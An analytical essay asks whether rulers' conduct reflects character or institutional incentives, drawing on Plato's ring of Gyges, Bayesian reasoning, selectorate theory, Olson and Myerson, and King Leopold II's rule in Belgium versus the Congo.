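# Institutional incentives versus personal character in explaining rulers' conduct

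## The question, and why good behaviour alone does not answer it

Some rulers treat the people under them well, and others rob, jail or kill them. Explanations of the difference focus on either the ruler's character, such as his generosity or cruelty, or his position. A ruler who would lose his army, his taxes or his throne by behaving badly has a reason to behave well whatever he values. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about how much character and position each matter, and political scientists and economists now try to measure this. It is hard to measure because both influence most rulers at once.

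Plato set out the difficulty in *The Republic*, a dialogue of the fourth century BC in which his teacher Socrates discusses what justice is and whether a person does better by being just. In Book II, Plato's brother Glaucon asks Socrates to show that justice is good in itself, apart from the rewards it usually brings. Glaucon says he does not believe the opposite case, but he argues it as hard as he can so that Socrates will answer it.

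### The ring of Gyges

His case starts with an account of where justice comes from. The best thing for a person would be to wrong others and get away with it, and the worst would be to suffer wrong without being able to retaliate. Most people cannot do the first and have good reason to fear the second, so they agree not to wrong one another and call the agreement law. Justice, on this account, is an agreement among people too weak to wrong others safely, and anyone strong enough to do so would be mad to keep it.

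In the story, Gyges was a shepherd in the service of the king of Lydia. An earthquake opened the ground where his flock was feeding, and he climbed down and found a hollow bronze horse with a corpse inside, wearing a gold ring. He took the ring. Later, sitting among the other shepherds, he happened to turn its setting towards his palm and vanished. He tried it several times and it always worked. He then got a place among the messengers to the court, seduced the queen, killed the king with her help and took the kingdom.

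Glaucon imagines a just man and an unjust man who each have a ring that makes them invisible. He says nobody would be strong enough to resist using it for wrongdoing. Both men would take what they liked from the market, walk into any house, and kill or free whomever they pleased. Glaucon calls this a great proof that people are just only because they have to be.

The story of Gyges's ring is weak proof that anyone would act unjustly if they could do so unseen. Gyges is one man in a legend, and Glaucon doesn't say what he was like before he found the ring. Glaucon predicts that everyone else would act the same way but doesn't show it. Even his brother Adeimantus, who continues the argument, allows that a few people may be exceptions because they have a divine hatred of injustice or have attained knowledge of the truth.

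But Glaucon makes a second point, which holds even if the prediction is false. He argues that a man known for justice receives honours and rewards for it, so nobody can tell whether he cares about justice or only about what it brings him. Glaucon therefore proposes a second thought experiment, in which everybody thinks the best of men is the worst, until the day he dies. The ring only removes the penalty for injustice, but this false reputation penalises justice, so anyone who stays just under it has shown that he was not acting for the rewards.

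Socrates' reply takes up most of the rest of *The Republic*. In Book IV he describes virtue as the health of the soul and vice as its disease, which would mean that injustice harms the unjust man even if nobody ever catches him. Later he turns to the tyrant, who has every opportunity to do as he likes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato’s Ethics and Politics in The Republic* reconstructs the argument, the tyrant's appetites have no limit, so he always has desires he cannot satisfy; he regrets his past failures to satisfy them and fears failing again. In Book X Socrates concludes that a man should do what is just whether he has the ring or not.

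The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies two gaps in this argument. Socrates compares the worst soul with the best one, but does not quite compare the luckiest unjust man with the unluckiest just man, as Glaucon had asked. He also does not show that a person with a well-ordered soul will do what justice requires. A plainer limit for the study of rulers is that Socrates only offers a reason why a person with the ring ought to be just. How many people would be just is a question of fact, which even the best moral argument could leave unanswered.

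### Character, dependence and unchecked power

Three terms make the question more exact.

*Character* means the values and dispositions a person would act on even if nobody could reward or punish them. Since that situation may never arise, nobody can infer character directly from a record of conduct. Under this strict definition, a king who spares his prisoners because he expects to answer for them after death is responding to an expected punishment, not acting from character. Socrates and Glaucon would agree, since they ask whether justice benefits a person when neither gods nor men can see it.

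*Dependence* is a ruler's need for other people's support, labour, taxes, obedience or trust to keep power or achieve the ruler's own aims. Power is *unchecked* when the people it affects cannot remove, block or punish whoever holds it.

Dependence and unchecked power can go together. A conqueror whose peasants have no hope of overthrowing him holds unchecked power over them, but he still needs them alive to grow his grain. A dictator who is safe from the population may still have much to fear from his palace guard. Even Gyges, whose ring freed him from punishment, needed a place among the messengers to reach the court and the queen's help to kill the king. A person who had the ring and needed nothing from anyone would be even further than Gyges from anything in the historical record.

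### How much a good record is worth

Take a ruler about whom an observer knows nothing, and suppose there are only two possibilities. Either the ruler is good, and behaves well with certainty, or the ruler is self-interested, and behaves well when it pays. The observer starts at even odds. The ruler needs the support of people who would desert a bad ruler, so a self-interested ruler in this position behaves well 95% of the time. The observer now sees the ruler behave well. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that the ruler is good:

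(0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.5 ÷ 0.975 ≈ 0.513

The observer has gone from 50% to about 51%. Everything turns on the 95%, that is, on how well the constraint works on a person who does not care. If the constraint is weaker, the same good behaviour is worth more:

| Chance that a self-interested ruler behaves well | Chance that the ruler is good, once the observer has seen good behaviour |
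|---|---|
| 95% | 51% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 5% | 95% |

An observer may learn no more from a long record of good behaviour than from a single good year, because the years are not independent tests. A self-interested ruler behaves well in the second year, as in the first, because the people he needs are still there. If the years were independent, ten good years would raise the observer's confidence to about 63% and twenty to about 74%. But suppose the 95% means that 95 in every 100 self-interested rulers see where their interest lies and always behave, while the other five misbehave from the start. Then twenty good years leave the observer at 51%, the same as after one.

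If a ruler's situation stays the same, an observer who is only 51% sure that the ruler is good can still expect good behaviour next year with a probability of about 98%, because good and self-interested rulers will both probably behave well. If the constraint is removed, and a self-interested ruler then behaves well only 20% of the time while a good one carries on as before, the expected rate of good behaviour drops to about 61%. The same record is therefore a much weaker basis for a forecast once the ruler no longer needs people.

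Bad behaviour under constraint can also mislead. In the simple model, a single bad act proves that the ruler is self-interested, but only because good rulers in that model never do wrong. A real ruler who must keep a dozen generals content may have little choice but to take money from everyone else to pay them, and a kinder successor would face the same pressure. If good rulers in that position behaved badly 4% of the time and self-interested ones 5%, a bad act would lower an observer's confidence that the ruler is good only from 50% to 44%.

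Conduct is still useful evidence when good and self-interested rulers would act differently, though such conduct may be rare. Suppose that 30% of good rulers would give up power they could safely have kept, and 1% of self-interested rulers would. Most good rulers would keep their power, but an observer who saw a ruler give it up would go from even odds that the ruler was good to about 97%. Glaucon's just man with the terrible reputation provides this sort of evidence, because his conduct requires a sacrifice that a self-interested man would not make.

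Another option is to design institutions as if every office-holder were self-interested. This rule, called the knave principle, requires no estimate of anyone's character, but it works only if the institutions can still bind the office-holder.

### Four explanations of bad rule

So far we have assumed that the ruler is self-interested. When rulers do govern badly, people explain it in at least four ways, and they often switch between these explanations without noticing.

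The first explanation is bad incentives. The ruler does harm because he benefits from it, or because supporters he needs insist on it. The second is selection, in which people of bad character are more likely to seek power, win it, or keep it. The third is corruption by power, in which holding power changes a person's conduct or values for the worse. The fourth is revelation, in which the ruler already had bad values and power only removed his reasons for hiding them. Adeimantus states this last view in a pure form, though he is repeating what others say and wants Socrates to refute it. On this view, the people who condemn injustice are those too weak to commit it, and a man who gains the power to do so "immediately becomes unjust as far as he can be". The word "immediately" fits revelation better than corruption, since a change of character would normally take some time.

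Writers on constitutions have long tried to guard against more than one of these. *Influence over Elected Officials* (2019), a set of lecture slides, quotes James Madison in Federalist 57, one of the essays written in defence of the United States constitution. Madison held that a constitution should first find rulers with the wisdom to see the common good and the virtue to pursue it, and should then take "the most effectual precautions for keeping them virtuous" while they hold office. The first step is a remedy for bad selection, but he would not have needed the second if he had thought that virtuous rulers would stay virtuous on their own.

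Modern work on elections makes a similar distinction. Fearon (2012), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, contrasts selecting good types of politician with sanctioning poor performance. Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2018) build this contrast into a model of American state governors, in which a good governor is motivated from within and so does not need the threat of losing office. This inner motivation is close to character as defined above. Election results are awkward evidence of it, because a governor who works hard out of conviction and one who works hard for re-election may both keep the job.

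The four explanations come apart when somebody removes the checks, replaces the ruler or puts the checks back.

| Explanation | The checks go | An ordinary person takes the ruler's place | The checks come back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad incentives | Conduct shifts at once, for better or worse | Behaves much as the ruler did | Conduct goes back to what it was |
| Selection of bad people | Conduct gets worse at once | Behaves better than the ruler did | Conduct improves, character stays bad |
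| Corruption by power | Conduct gets worse over time, even in people who began well | Starts well, then goes the same way | Conduct may stay worse than it was at the start |
| Bad values revealed | Conduct gets worse at once | Behaves as badly, if the values are common | Conduct improves, character stays bad |

The entry for incentives says "for better or worse" because the direction of change depends on which incentive is removed. If the ruler was robbing the country to pay his generals, no longer needing to pay them removes his reason to rob, and he should improve if he has some goodwill. If only fear of revolt was restraining him, he will get worse once that fear is gone. Once all outside incentives are gone, an incentive-based explanation needs an assumption about his character to predict what he will do, usually that he is self-interested.

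Selection and revelation are also hard to tell apart by watching one ruler, because both allow a man to behave decently until he is safe and then stop. They differ on whether other people would do the same in his place. If the problem is selection, choosing rulers differently, perhaps even by lot, would help, but if Glaucon's speech is right and the values are nearly universal, it would make no difference who ruled. Plato took selection seriously too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts eight places where Socrates says that the philosophers of his ideal city will have to be compelled to rule, and he trusts them with power partly because they would rather not have it.

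Several of the explanations may hold for the same person. A greedy man may win power because he is greedy, hide his greed while he needs allies, and then become worse in office than he intended.

### From known rulers to a ruler who needs nobody

The answer matters for enhanced humans, people whose intelligence has been raised well beyond its natural level by genetic or neural technology. A sufficiently capable one might need other people far less than any king has. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares favour careful enhancement as a way to get help with making AI safe. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that the candidates should start out "visibly altruistic". Those candidates would still need other people, so the 51% problem arises again in judging what their visible altruism shows.

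An inquiry that hopes to do better than 51% can go in six steps.

1. Find whom the ruler needs. Selectorate theory, which explains policy by the size of the group whose support keeps a ruler in power, gives one way of doing this.
2. Vary the constraints and hold the person fixed, by finding a ruler who faced strong checks at one time or place and weak ones at another.
3. Vary the person and hold the constraints fixed, by looking at what happens to a country when one leader replaces another for reasons that have nothing to do with how the country is doing.
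4. Examine the mechanisms, above all whether bad people seek power or power makes people bad.
5. Test conduct without punishment, among ordinary people who can cheat or take from others and know that nobody will find out.
6. Extrapolate to a person who needs no one, which means going beyond every case in the first five steps, since all the people in them needed somebody.

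## Working out whom a ruler needs

Kings, dictators and presidents all need supporters, but they differ in how many they need and how easily they can replace them. Selectorate theory uses these two differences to explain a government's policies. It assumes that every ruler wants to stay in power, whatever else he wants. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out the theory in full in their 2003 book *The Logic of Political Survival*. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) had already presented the core of the mathematics.

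### The selectorate and the winning coalition

A political system can be described by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate, S, is everyone who has a say in choosing the ruler and some chance of joining the ruling group. The winning coalition, W, is the smallest group of supporters the ruler must keep to stay in power. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the winning coalition is however many voters the electoral rules require. The lecture slides *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* give a one-party state's selectorate as the party's members and its winning coalition as the party's central committee. In a military junta, the selectorate is the officers, and the winning coalition is some critical group of generals and colonels.

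The ruler can spend his budget on public goods or private goods. Public goods, such as national security or honest courts, benefit everyone. Private goods, such as bribes, monopolies and jobs for cronies, go only to the supporters he chooses. He keeps whatever he does not spend.

A challenger then tries to win over some of the ruler's supporters. He can promise to spend the entire budget, but he cannot guarantee them private goods for long. They already have places in the ruler's coalition, and if they help the challenger into power, he may replace them with people he likes better. Nobody knows in advance who those people will be, so each member of the selectorate has a W/S chance of a lasting place in the new coalition. That chance is one in five if ten officers rule with the backing of a corps of fifty, and one in 100,000 if ten people rule through a party of a million.

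A supporter in the second system would almost certainly lose his place if he changed sides, and that place is valuable because only ten people share the private goods. So he stays loyal for much less than the challenger offers, and the ruler can keep the difference.

### A simplified linear example

The numbers below come from a simplified version of the theory in which each extra unit of benefit is worth as much as the last. It resembles the model in *Institutions, Incentives, and Power*, except that here a ruler can buy any amount of the public good rather than all or none of it.

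The budget is 1,000 and the selectorate is 1,000 people. It costs 1 to give one unit of benefit to one person, and 400 to give one unit to everybody.

If the challenger spends everything on public goods, he can give each person 1,000 ÷ 400 = 2.5 units. If he spends everything on private goods, each of his W supporters gets 1,000 ÷ W units, but any given person has only a W ÷ 1,000 chance of being one of them. That promise is therefore worth an average of 1 unit per person, however large W is. His best promise is to spend everything on public goods.

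The ruler has to match 2.5 only for his own supporters, who are sure of their places. Private goods would cost him 2.5 × W and public goods would cost him 1,000, so he picks whichever is cheaper. His supporters stay with him if his offer equals his rival's.

| Supporters the ruler must keep (W) | Cheapest way to keep them | Cost | What the ruler keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Private goods | 25 | 975 |
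| 100 | Private goods | 250 | 750 |
| 200 | Private goods | 500 | 500 |
| 400 or more | Public goods | 1,000 | 0 |

At exactly 400 the two methods cost the same, and above 400 public goods are cheaper. People outside the coalition get nothing from the first three rulers and 2.5 units each from the last. The last ruler can provide this without caring about them any more than the others do.

The size of the selectorate makes no difference in this table because the challenger is promising public goods, which nobody can be excluded from. It does matter when public goods are expensive. If a public unit costs 2,000, the whole budget buys only half a unit for everyone, and the challenger does better to promise private goods, worth 1,000 ÷ S a head. With a selectorate of 500, that is 2 units, so a ruler with 100 supporters pays 200 and keeps 800. With a selectorate of 1,000, it is 1 unit, so he pays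 100 and keeps 900. Doubling the selectorate halves the price of each supporter's loyalty because twice as many people could take his place.

Rulers and subjects therefore want different institutions. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a ruler would most like a small coalition and universal suffrage, which in practice means rigged elections. People outside the coalition want a large coalition and a small selectorate. Members of a small coalition side with the ruler, since newcomers would dilute their rewards, but once the coalition passes a certain size, they gain from further expansion because it forces the ruler to spend more on them.

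### How the published model differs

In the published model, people value each extra unit of a good less than the one before. The ruler therefore offers a mixture and shifts it gradually towards public goods as his coalition grows, with no sudden switch at 400. A second version of *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* has diminishing returns to public goods, and its formulas are simple enough to work with. With a budget R, the ruler spends W × (R/S + ln(S/W)) in total, of which W goes on public goods. If the budget is 2,000 and the selectorate is 1,000, a ruler with 10 supporters spends about 66, including 10 on public goods. With 100 supporters he spends about 430, including 100 on public goods, and with 400 he spends about 1,167, including 400. Even the ruler with 10 supporters provides some public goods, because the first few roads and wells are worth a lot to those supporters.

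The published model also runs over many rounds. The challenger can pay the people who bring him to power in full in the first round, and the W/S gamble begins only afterward. A supporter therefore chooses between a windfall now and a secure place for years, so patient supporters cost less to keep. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues write that in their theory "patience is not a virtue", because patient citizens get less from their rulers.

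The windfall a rival can offer matters a good deal when the coalition is tiny. Assuming only private goods, no diminishing returns, a budget of 1,000, a selectorate of 1,000, and supporters who value next year's reward at 90% of this year's, the model's condition for loyalty requires a ruler with 100 supporters to spend about 110 a year and a ruler with 10 to spend about 101. A ruler with one supporter still has to spend about 100, much more than a ruler who needed nobody, because a rival can offer that one supporter the whole treasury for a year.

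Everything so far applies to coalitions of up to about half the selectorate. If a challenger needs more than that to remove a ruler, the ruler can stay in office by keeping just enough supporters to leave the challenger short. Raising W then lets him rely on fewer people, and he provides fewer public goods. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think such systems are rare.

### What the ruler does with the surplus

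In the linear example, the ruler's bill is 2.5 × W. As W falls to zero, so does the bill, and the whole budget becomes discretionary surplus, which he can spend as he likes. The same is true with diminishing returns. In the repeated game, the bill does not fall to zero as the coalition approaches one person, but with no coalition there is nobody for the ruler to pay or a challenger to bribe.

The theory does not cover a ruler who needs no supporters. *Selectorate Theory*, an introduction on the discussion site LessWrong, starts from the premise that "no leader can rule alone". If the model were extended to a ruler who could, it would still give the size of his surplus, which would be everything, but it would not predict how he spends it. In the published model, a ruler's payoff rises with whatever he does not spend on his supporters, and the equations do not distinguish a ruler who builds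 a palace with it from one who builds hospitals. What he does with it depends on his character and on whether he knows how to achieve what he wants.

In the linear example, a ruler who has 10 supporters and wants to help everyone can spend all 1,000 on public goods, giving each person 2.5 units. His supporters get as much as the challenger could promise them, so they stay. A ruler who cares about nobody but has 500 supporters will spend his budget the same way, because he has to. An observer can learn something about the first ruler's character from his spending, since he could have kept 975 for himself, but almost nothing about the second's.

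Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, accepts that character matters once an autocrat has satisfied his coalition, because he can then spend the rest on good works "if he or she happens to be civic minded". His examples are Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore, and Deng Xiaoping, who led China's economic reforms. He thinks such rulers are uncommon and that most of them have bad ideas about how to help. He believes Mao Zedong and Fidel Castro sincerely wanted to improve the lives of the poor, but their programmes caused great hardship. Most autocrats, he writes, seem simply to loot the state. This is his informed impression, as he did not count them.

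He is much less interested in the character of democratic leaders. They have to act as if they were civic-minded or risk losing office, and whether they really are "cannot easily be discerned and probably does not matter". That is reasonable if the question is how they will govern while voters can remove them.

Bueno de Mesquita also gives a reason to distrust the first years of an autocrat's rule. For the first couple of years an autocrat is more likely to lose power than a democratic leader is, because his supporters do not yet know whether he will keep paying them. After that he is considerably safer. A new autocrat therefore has some reason to govern like a democrat until he has consolidated his position and can show what he is really like. An outsider could think that power had slowly corrupted a decent man, though his values may not have changed.

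### Needing subjects' work

A ruler can need people who have no say in whether he rules. The economist Mancur Olson made this point in a 1993 article, "Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development", by comparing two kinds of bandit. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, since whatever he leaves behind will go to the next gang. A stationary bandit controls one territory and steals from the same people every year, so he gains if they have more to steal. He takes a regular share, in effect a tax, and protects his subjects from other thieves. Olson had in mind Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s, whose subjects preferred his heavy taxes to the raids of a roving band.

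Suppose the ruler's subjects would produce 1,000 if he took nothing, and 100 less for every 10 percentage points of tax. At a tax of 90% they produce 100 and he collects 90. At 50% they produce 500 and he collects 250, the most he can get. At that rate, he would build a dam that costs 100 if it raised output by 300, because his half of the gain would be 150. He wouldn't build it if it raised output by only 150, because his half would be 75, even though he and his subjects together would gain 50.

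The stationary bandit builds the first dam without any goodwill, but only while he expects to be around to collect. If he thinks he will lose the territory next month, next year's harvest is worth nothing to him, and he has the same reason to take everything as the roving bandit. His incentive to build also depends on living off his subjects' output, which a ruler with income from oil may need far less.

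Olson and Martin McGuire later developed the idea into a model in which a ruling group chooses taxes and public goods without facing a challenger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues note that this model agrees with theirs on the main point, that a more inclusive ruling group provides more public goods and takes less for itself. When they extend their model to taxation, rulers with small coalitions, whom they call "reverse Robin Hoods", set taxes to raise as much revenue as possible, then compensate or exempt their supporters.

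A ruler can need people's output without needing their support to stay in power. A conqueror who lives off his peasants' grain, and whom nobody could overthrow, has a winning coalition (W) of zero. He can spend the surplus as he pleases, but the size of next year's budget depends on how he has treated the peasants.

### Needing to be believed

Someone who wants power usually has to recruit helpers before he has anything to pay them with. Myerson (2008) models this problem in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, using an island that yields its ruler a steady income. Challengers arrive at random times, and the ruler needs captains to fight for him to beat them. He promises to pay the captains if he wins, but no outside authority can enforce the promise.

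If a leader could cheat his captains without consequence, he would keep the money he had promised them. Captains who foresaw this would not fight for him, so he could not recruit anyone. Myerson then relaxes the assumption by letting each cheated captain desert, though the others do not hear of it. The leader can now recruit some captains, but fewer than he would like, because they suspect he will secretly cheat some of them after the battle to reduce his payroll.

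A ruler does better if he gathers his captains in a court, where they learn how he treats each of them and can all abandon him if he cheats one. Because this makes him easier to bring down, more people are willing to fight for him. Myerson sees the court as the beginning of constitutional government. He takes the idea from Xenophon's account of Cyrus the Great, the founder of the Persian Empire, who built his power on a reputation for rewarding his captains generously.

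How firmly the court binds a ruler depends on how often he expects to need it. Suppose the island yields 1,000 a year, the ruler discounts the future at 5% a year, and every challenger is exactly as strong as he is. If a challenger arrives once every five years on average, Myerson's formulas imply that the ruler will honour promises to pay his captains up to 400 a year in total. If challengers come once in fifty years, the limit falls to about 143. If they never come, the limit is zero and he will break his promises to all his captains.

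This makes it hard to become an unchecked ruler by recruiting followers, since sensible followers will refuse to help a leader unless they keep some hold over him after the victory. A leader known to be honest might persuade them to help him without that hold, but they would have to judge his character from how he behaved when he needed them. The court does little for the rest of the population. In Myerson's account, the basic contract is between the leader and the people who fight for him, and he could keep it perfectly while robbing everybody else.

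Myerson's argument also suggests that supporters' ability to coordinate, which selectorate theory leaves out, may matter as much as their number. In the theory, a coalition of ten is weaker than a coalition of a thousand because the ruler can buy its support for less. But ten generals who dine together can find out what he has done to one of them and act on it the same evening, while a thousand scattered officers cannot.

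### Testing the theory across countries

*The Logic of Political Survival* tested selectorate theory against about thirty measures of government performance. It had no direct count of coalition sizes, so it used indices built from Polity, a standard dataset on political regimes. The index for W, the size of the winning coalition, has five possible values and combines the type of regime with how open and competitive politics is. The index for S, the size of the selectorate, has three values and depends on how the country selects its legislature. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues report that larger coalitions went with higher incomes, faster growth, more civil liberties, better public health and less war, and smaller ones with more corruption. The estimated effects were large, with a move from the smallest coalition to the largest adding nearly 13.5 years to life expectancy.

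Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a serious mistake in the book's statistics. The index for W has a correlation of about 0.8 with ordinary measures of democracy, so a fair test has to hold democracy constant. The book's analysis was meant to do this, but it used W and S to predict each country's democracy score and then included only the part of the score they failed to predict. That gave W the credit for everything it shared with democracy. Clarke and Stone proved that the estimated effect of W is exactly the same as if democracy had been left out.

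They then repeated the tests with the real democracy scores. Larger coalitions were now associated with lower government spending, not higher as in the original test. Of 70 estimates in the book's two central chapters, 28 were no longer statistically significant and another 5 were significant in the opposite direction. The faulty method had exaggerated the effect of W in 64 of the 70. The corrected effect on life expectancy was less than three and a half years, less than a quarter of the original estimate. Clarke and Stone acknowledged that the theory might still be right and the data too crude to show it. But when they tried a different measure of W/S, 10 results were significantly against the theory, 17 were inconclusive and only 2 supported it.

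In *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) accepted the criticism of the method but not the conclusion. They ran new tests that controlled for the elements of democracy other than coalition size. Coalition size had a statistically significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public and private goods. It also explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did for 25 of the 31.

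Much of this disagreement is about which parts of democracy are separate from W. Competitive elections help make a coalition large. If they improve government by doing so, then holding the whole democracy score constant removes part of the effect the theory describes. If they improve it in some other way, for instance because a free press comes with them, then a test that omits such factors overstates the effect of W. An index with five values separates the two poorly. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith published a new indicator of coalition size in 2022 and tested it against standard measures of regime type. A finer scale should help, but it cannot by itself settle which parts of democracy should count as part of W.

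Character may also explain some of these results. Elections can improve health by selecting good politicians as well as by punishing bad ones, so even the 28 successes out of 31 are only partly evidence about incentives.

*Coalition Formation and Selectorate Theory* (Bausch 2017) reports an experiment in which the leaders of small groups played a game against other groups and then divided the winnings among their own members, who decided whether to keep them as leader. The number of members a leader had to satisfy varied between groups. Leaders who needed many members relied heavily on public goods, while those who needed few were more likely to give private goods to particular members. The participants had none of the political parties, newspapers or long democratic traditions that usually accompany large coalitions, so the experiment is better evidence than the cross-country data that the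 incentive works as the theory describes. It is weaker evidence about how much the incentive matters to a dictator, who stands to lose far more than a share of a game's winnings.

### Who is in the coalition, and who might revolt

The theory does worst among dictatorships, where most of the difficult cases are. Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, point out that China, Vietnam and North Korea have identical scores on W and S for nearly the whole period the data cover, yet China and Vietnam went on to grow quickly while North Korea stayed poor. Judging by its score on W, the Philippines should have grown considerably faster than Taiwan or South Korea between 1950 and 1970, but it grew more slowly.

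Gallagher and Hanson trace these failures to two simplifications. One is the assumption that every member of the selectorate wants the same things, so that only a coalition's size matters and not who belongs to it. South Korea's rulers depended on a narrow alliance with big industrialists, who wanted industrial growth. A ruler with no interest in the public could please them by building ports and training engineers, which would also benefit many others.

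The original theory also gives people outside the selectorate no power except to work less when taxes are too high. In reality they may revolt. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith later added revolution to the theory, but they kept all public goods, including roads, clinics and free speech, in a single bundle, so a ruler can only provide more of everything or less of everything. This does not allow for how China's government handled unrest between 1997 and 2001, when state-owned firms laid off more than 30 million people. In many cases the authorities paid the workers what they were owed and arrested the organisers.

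In *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (2015), Gallagher and Hanson add that W and S may have no clear meaning in a dictatorship without working rules of succession, because people may not know whose support a new leader would need and so can't count those supporters. They also think the indices are too poor to support the book's central claims about how long rulers survive, and conclude that the theory is "a blunt instrument for understanding authoritarian rule".

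These objections don't refute the basic idea that rulers depend on others, but they make it harder to say how much freedom a particular ruler has. Bueno de Mesquita counts Deng Xiaoping among the civic-minded autocrats, which would make China's growth a result of what Deng chose to do with his surplus. Gallagher and Hanson think Deng had less choice. In their account, he had to keep the population from revolting, and he won his reforms by promoting provincial officials who stood to gain from them. Mao had ruled through the same party with an equally tiny coalition, but his Great Leap Forward ended in famine. The different outcomes may be due to Deng's character or to a change in whose support he needed.

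## Comparing the same ruler under different constraints

Both the ruler and his circumstances changed between Mao and Deng. If a single ruler governed under two sets of institutions, his character alone cannot explain why he behaved differently under each. If he governed well when people could check him and badly when they could not, the checks are a likely cause of the difference.

When a ruler behaves differently under different institutions, the institutions are only a likely cause, because the country or decade has usually changed too and may also affect how he behaves. Comparing two countries he governed in the same years removes a few of these differences, such as his age and experience. Even then, the comparison measures only how the constraints affected one man, and a kinder man might have behaved well in both countries.

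### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

Leopold II was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909. From 1885 to 1908 he also owned the Congo Free State, a territory in central Africa, as his personal property. Bueno de Mesquita considers Leopold's rule over both a nearly perfect natural experiment.

In Belgium, Leopold inherited a constitution that made him share power with an elected parliament. He had more influence than most constitutional monarchs and twice removed cabinets whose policies he disliked, but he complained openly that the constitution tied his hands. Early in his reign, 137,000 of Belgium's nearly six million people could vote, or about 2.3%. In 1886 he backed a large programme of road and railway building to reduce unemployment. In 1889 he supported a law that banned employing children under twelve and limited older children to twelve hours of work a day. Bueno de Mesquita gives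 him some of the credit for universal male suffrage.

In the Congo, which he never visited, Leopold had no parliament or voters to restrain him. His agents first took ivory and then forced villagers to gather wild rubber. One concession company typically demanded three to four kilos of dried rubber from each man every fortnight, and an official in another district estimated that meeting the quotas took about 24 days of work a month. The Force Publique, Leopold's army in the Congo, paid its men low salaries and large commissions on the rubber they brought in. Soldiers and company guards flogged or killed people who fell short, destroyed villages that refused to work and held women and chiefs hostage. Officers wanted proof that soldiers had not wasted cartridges on hunting, so soldiers brought them the right hands of the people they had shot, and sometimes cut hands from living people to account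 for missing cartridges. The state built roads only where they helped to move rubber. After years of protest abroad, the Belgian government took the colony from Leopold in 1908.

Nobody knows how many people died, because there was no census until 1924, when the population was about ten million. Adam Hochschild, in *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998), estimated that the population had fallen by about ten million. He relied on a Belgian commission of 1919, which judged that it had halved, and on local research that seemed to agree. The historian Jan Vansina had also supported the estimate of one half but later withdrew it. He found that the Kuba population rose until about 1900 and then fell by a quarter by 1919, mainly because of disease. He estimated that violence killed less than 5% of the population he studied. In 2020 the demographer Jean-Paul Sanderson calculated that the population of the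 whole territory could have fallen by one to five million, and thought the lower end most plausible.

These are estimates of the fall in population, which includes deaths from disease and hunger as well as a drop in births. Bueno de Mesquita writes that as many as ten million people may have been killed, treating one of the highest estimates of the decline as a count of killings. The Globalist's *Dateline Congo* (2010), adapted from one of his books, goes further and says the Force Publique murdered perhaps that many. Leopold was still responsible for much of the disease and hunger, because forced labour kept people from their fields and soldiers carried infections across the country. Even by the lowest of these estimates, his conduct in the Congo differed enormously from his conduct in Belgium.

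### How much of the Belgian record was Leopold's own

The evidence that Leopold governed Belgium well is weaker. A constitutional king needs ministers and a parliament to pass his laws, so they were responsible for some of the good government. These checks may have let others make the decisions without giving him any reason to decide differently.

Bueno de Mesquita also gives Leopold too much credit. He lists compulsory primary education among Leopold's reforms, but Belgium introduced it in 1914, five years after Leopold died. Parliament extended the vote to all adult men in 1893 during a general strike, and gave extra votes to those with property or education. Bueno de Mesquita's own chart of democracy scores shows that Leopold sustained Belgian democracy but did not expand it. He also reports that Belgian energy use, a rough sign of economic activity, grew faster under Leopold, but the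 coefficients from his statistical test imply that it grew about half as fast as in the other years between 1830 and 1991.

Fear of revolt explains why Leopold helped workers in the 1880s better than the size of the winning coalition does, because the workers who gained most from the reforms could not vote. In 1886, strikes and riots spread through Belgium's industrial south and troops fired on the crowds. The public works and the child-labour law came afterwards. If fear moved him, Leopold was still responding to an incentive, but it came from people outside the selectorate.

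### Race, distance and rubber

Belgium and the Congo differed in more than their institutions. Leopold, a European of his time, may have cared less about the Congolese because they were black. He never had to see what his agents did. The Congo also had rubber, which was in great demand, and almost no civil service to supervise the people collecting it.

Bueno de Mesquita tests whether racism explains the difference by looking at Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled the same country from 1965 to 1997. It was called Zaire for most of that time. Mobutu was Congolese, and he too depended on a small group of supporters. He stole much of the country's foreign aid and, by Bueno de Mesquita's account, killed hundreds of thousands of people. Under him, Zaire was poorer than the average African country and tortured more of its people. Bueno de Mesquita argues that since racism cannot explain Mobutu's conduct,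 it isn't needed to explain Leopold's.

Mobutu's case shows that a ruler can plunder the Congo without being a racist. But two rulers can do similar things for different reasons, and Leopold might have treated white subjects better even if nobody could stop him. Mobutu's toll was also much smaller, by Bueno de Mesquita's own figures. The comparison doesn't rule out the country's wealth as a motive, because Leopold had rubber and Mobutu had copper. Bueno de Mesquita accepts that these resources made the Congo especially attractive to an oppressive ruler. The comparison doesn't rule out bad character either, since Mobutu may simply have been another cruel and greedy man.

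The French colony next door is a more useful comparison. From 1899 France gave private companies similar concessions there, and they too took hostages and forced villagers to gather rubber. France was a republic with millions of voters, so neither Leopold's character nor his lack of a parliament was necessary for this kind of abuse. Both colonies had valuable rubber and inhabitants with no say in their government. Bueno de Mesquita argues that governments at home restrained other colonial powers at least modestly, and that abuses elsewhere did not reach the Congo's level. If he is right, those checks reduced abuse but did not prevent it.

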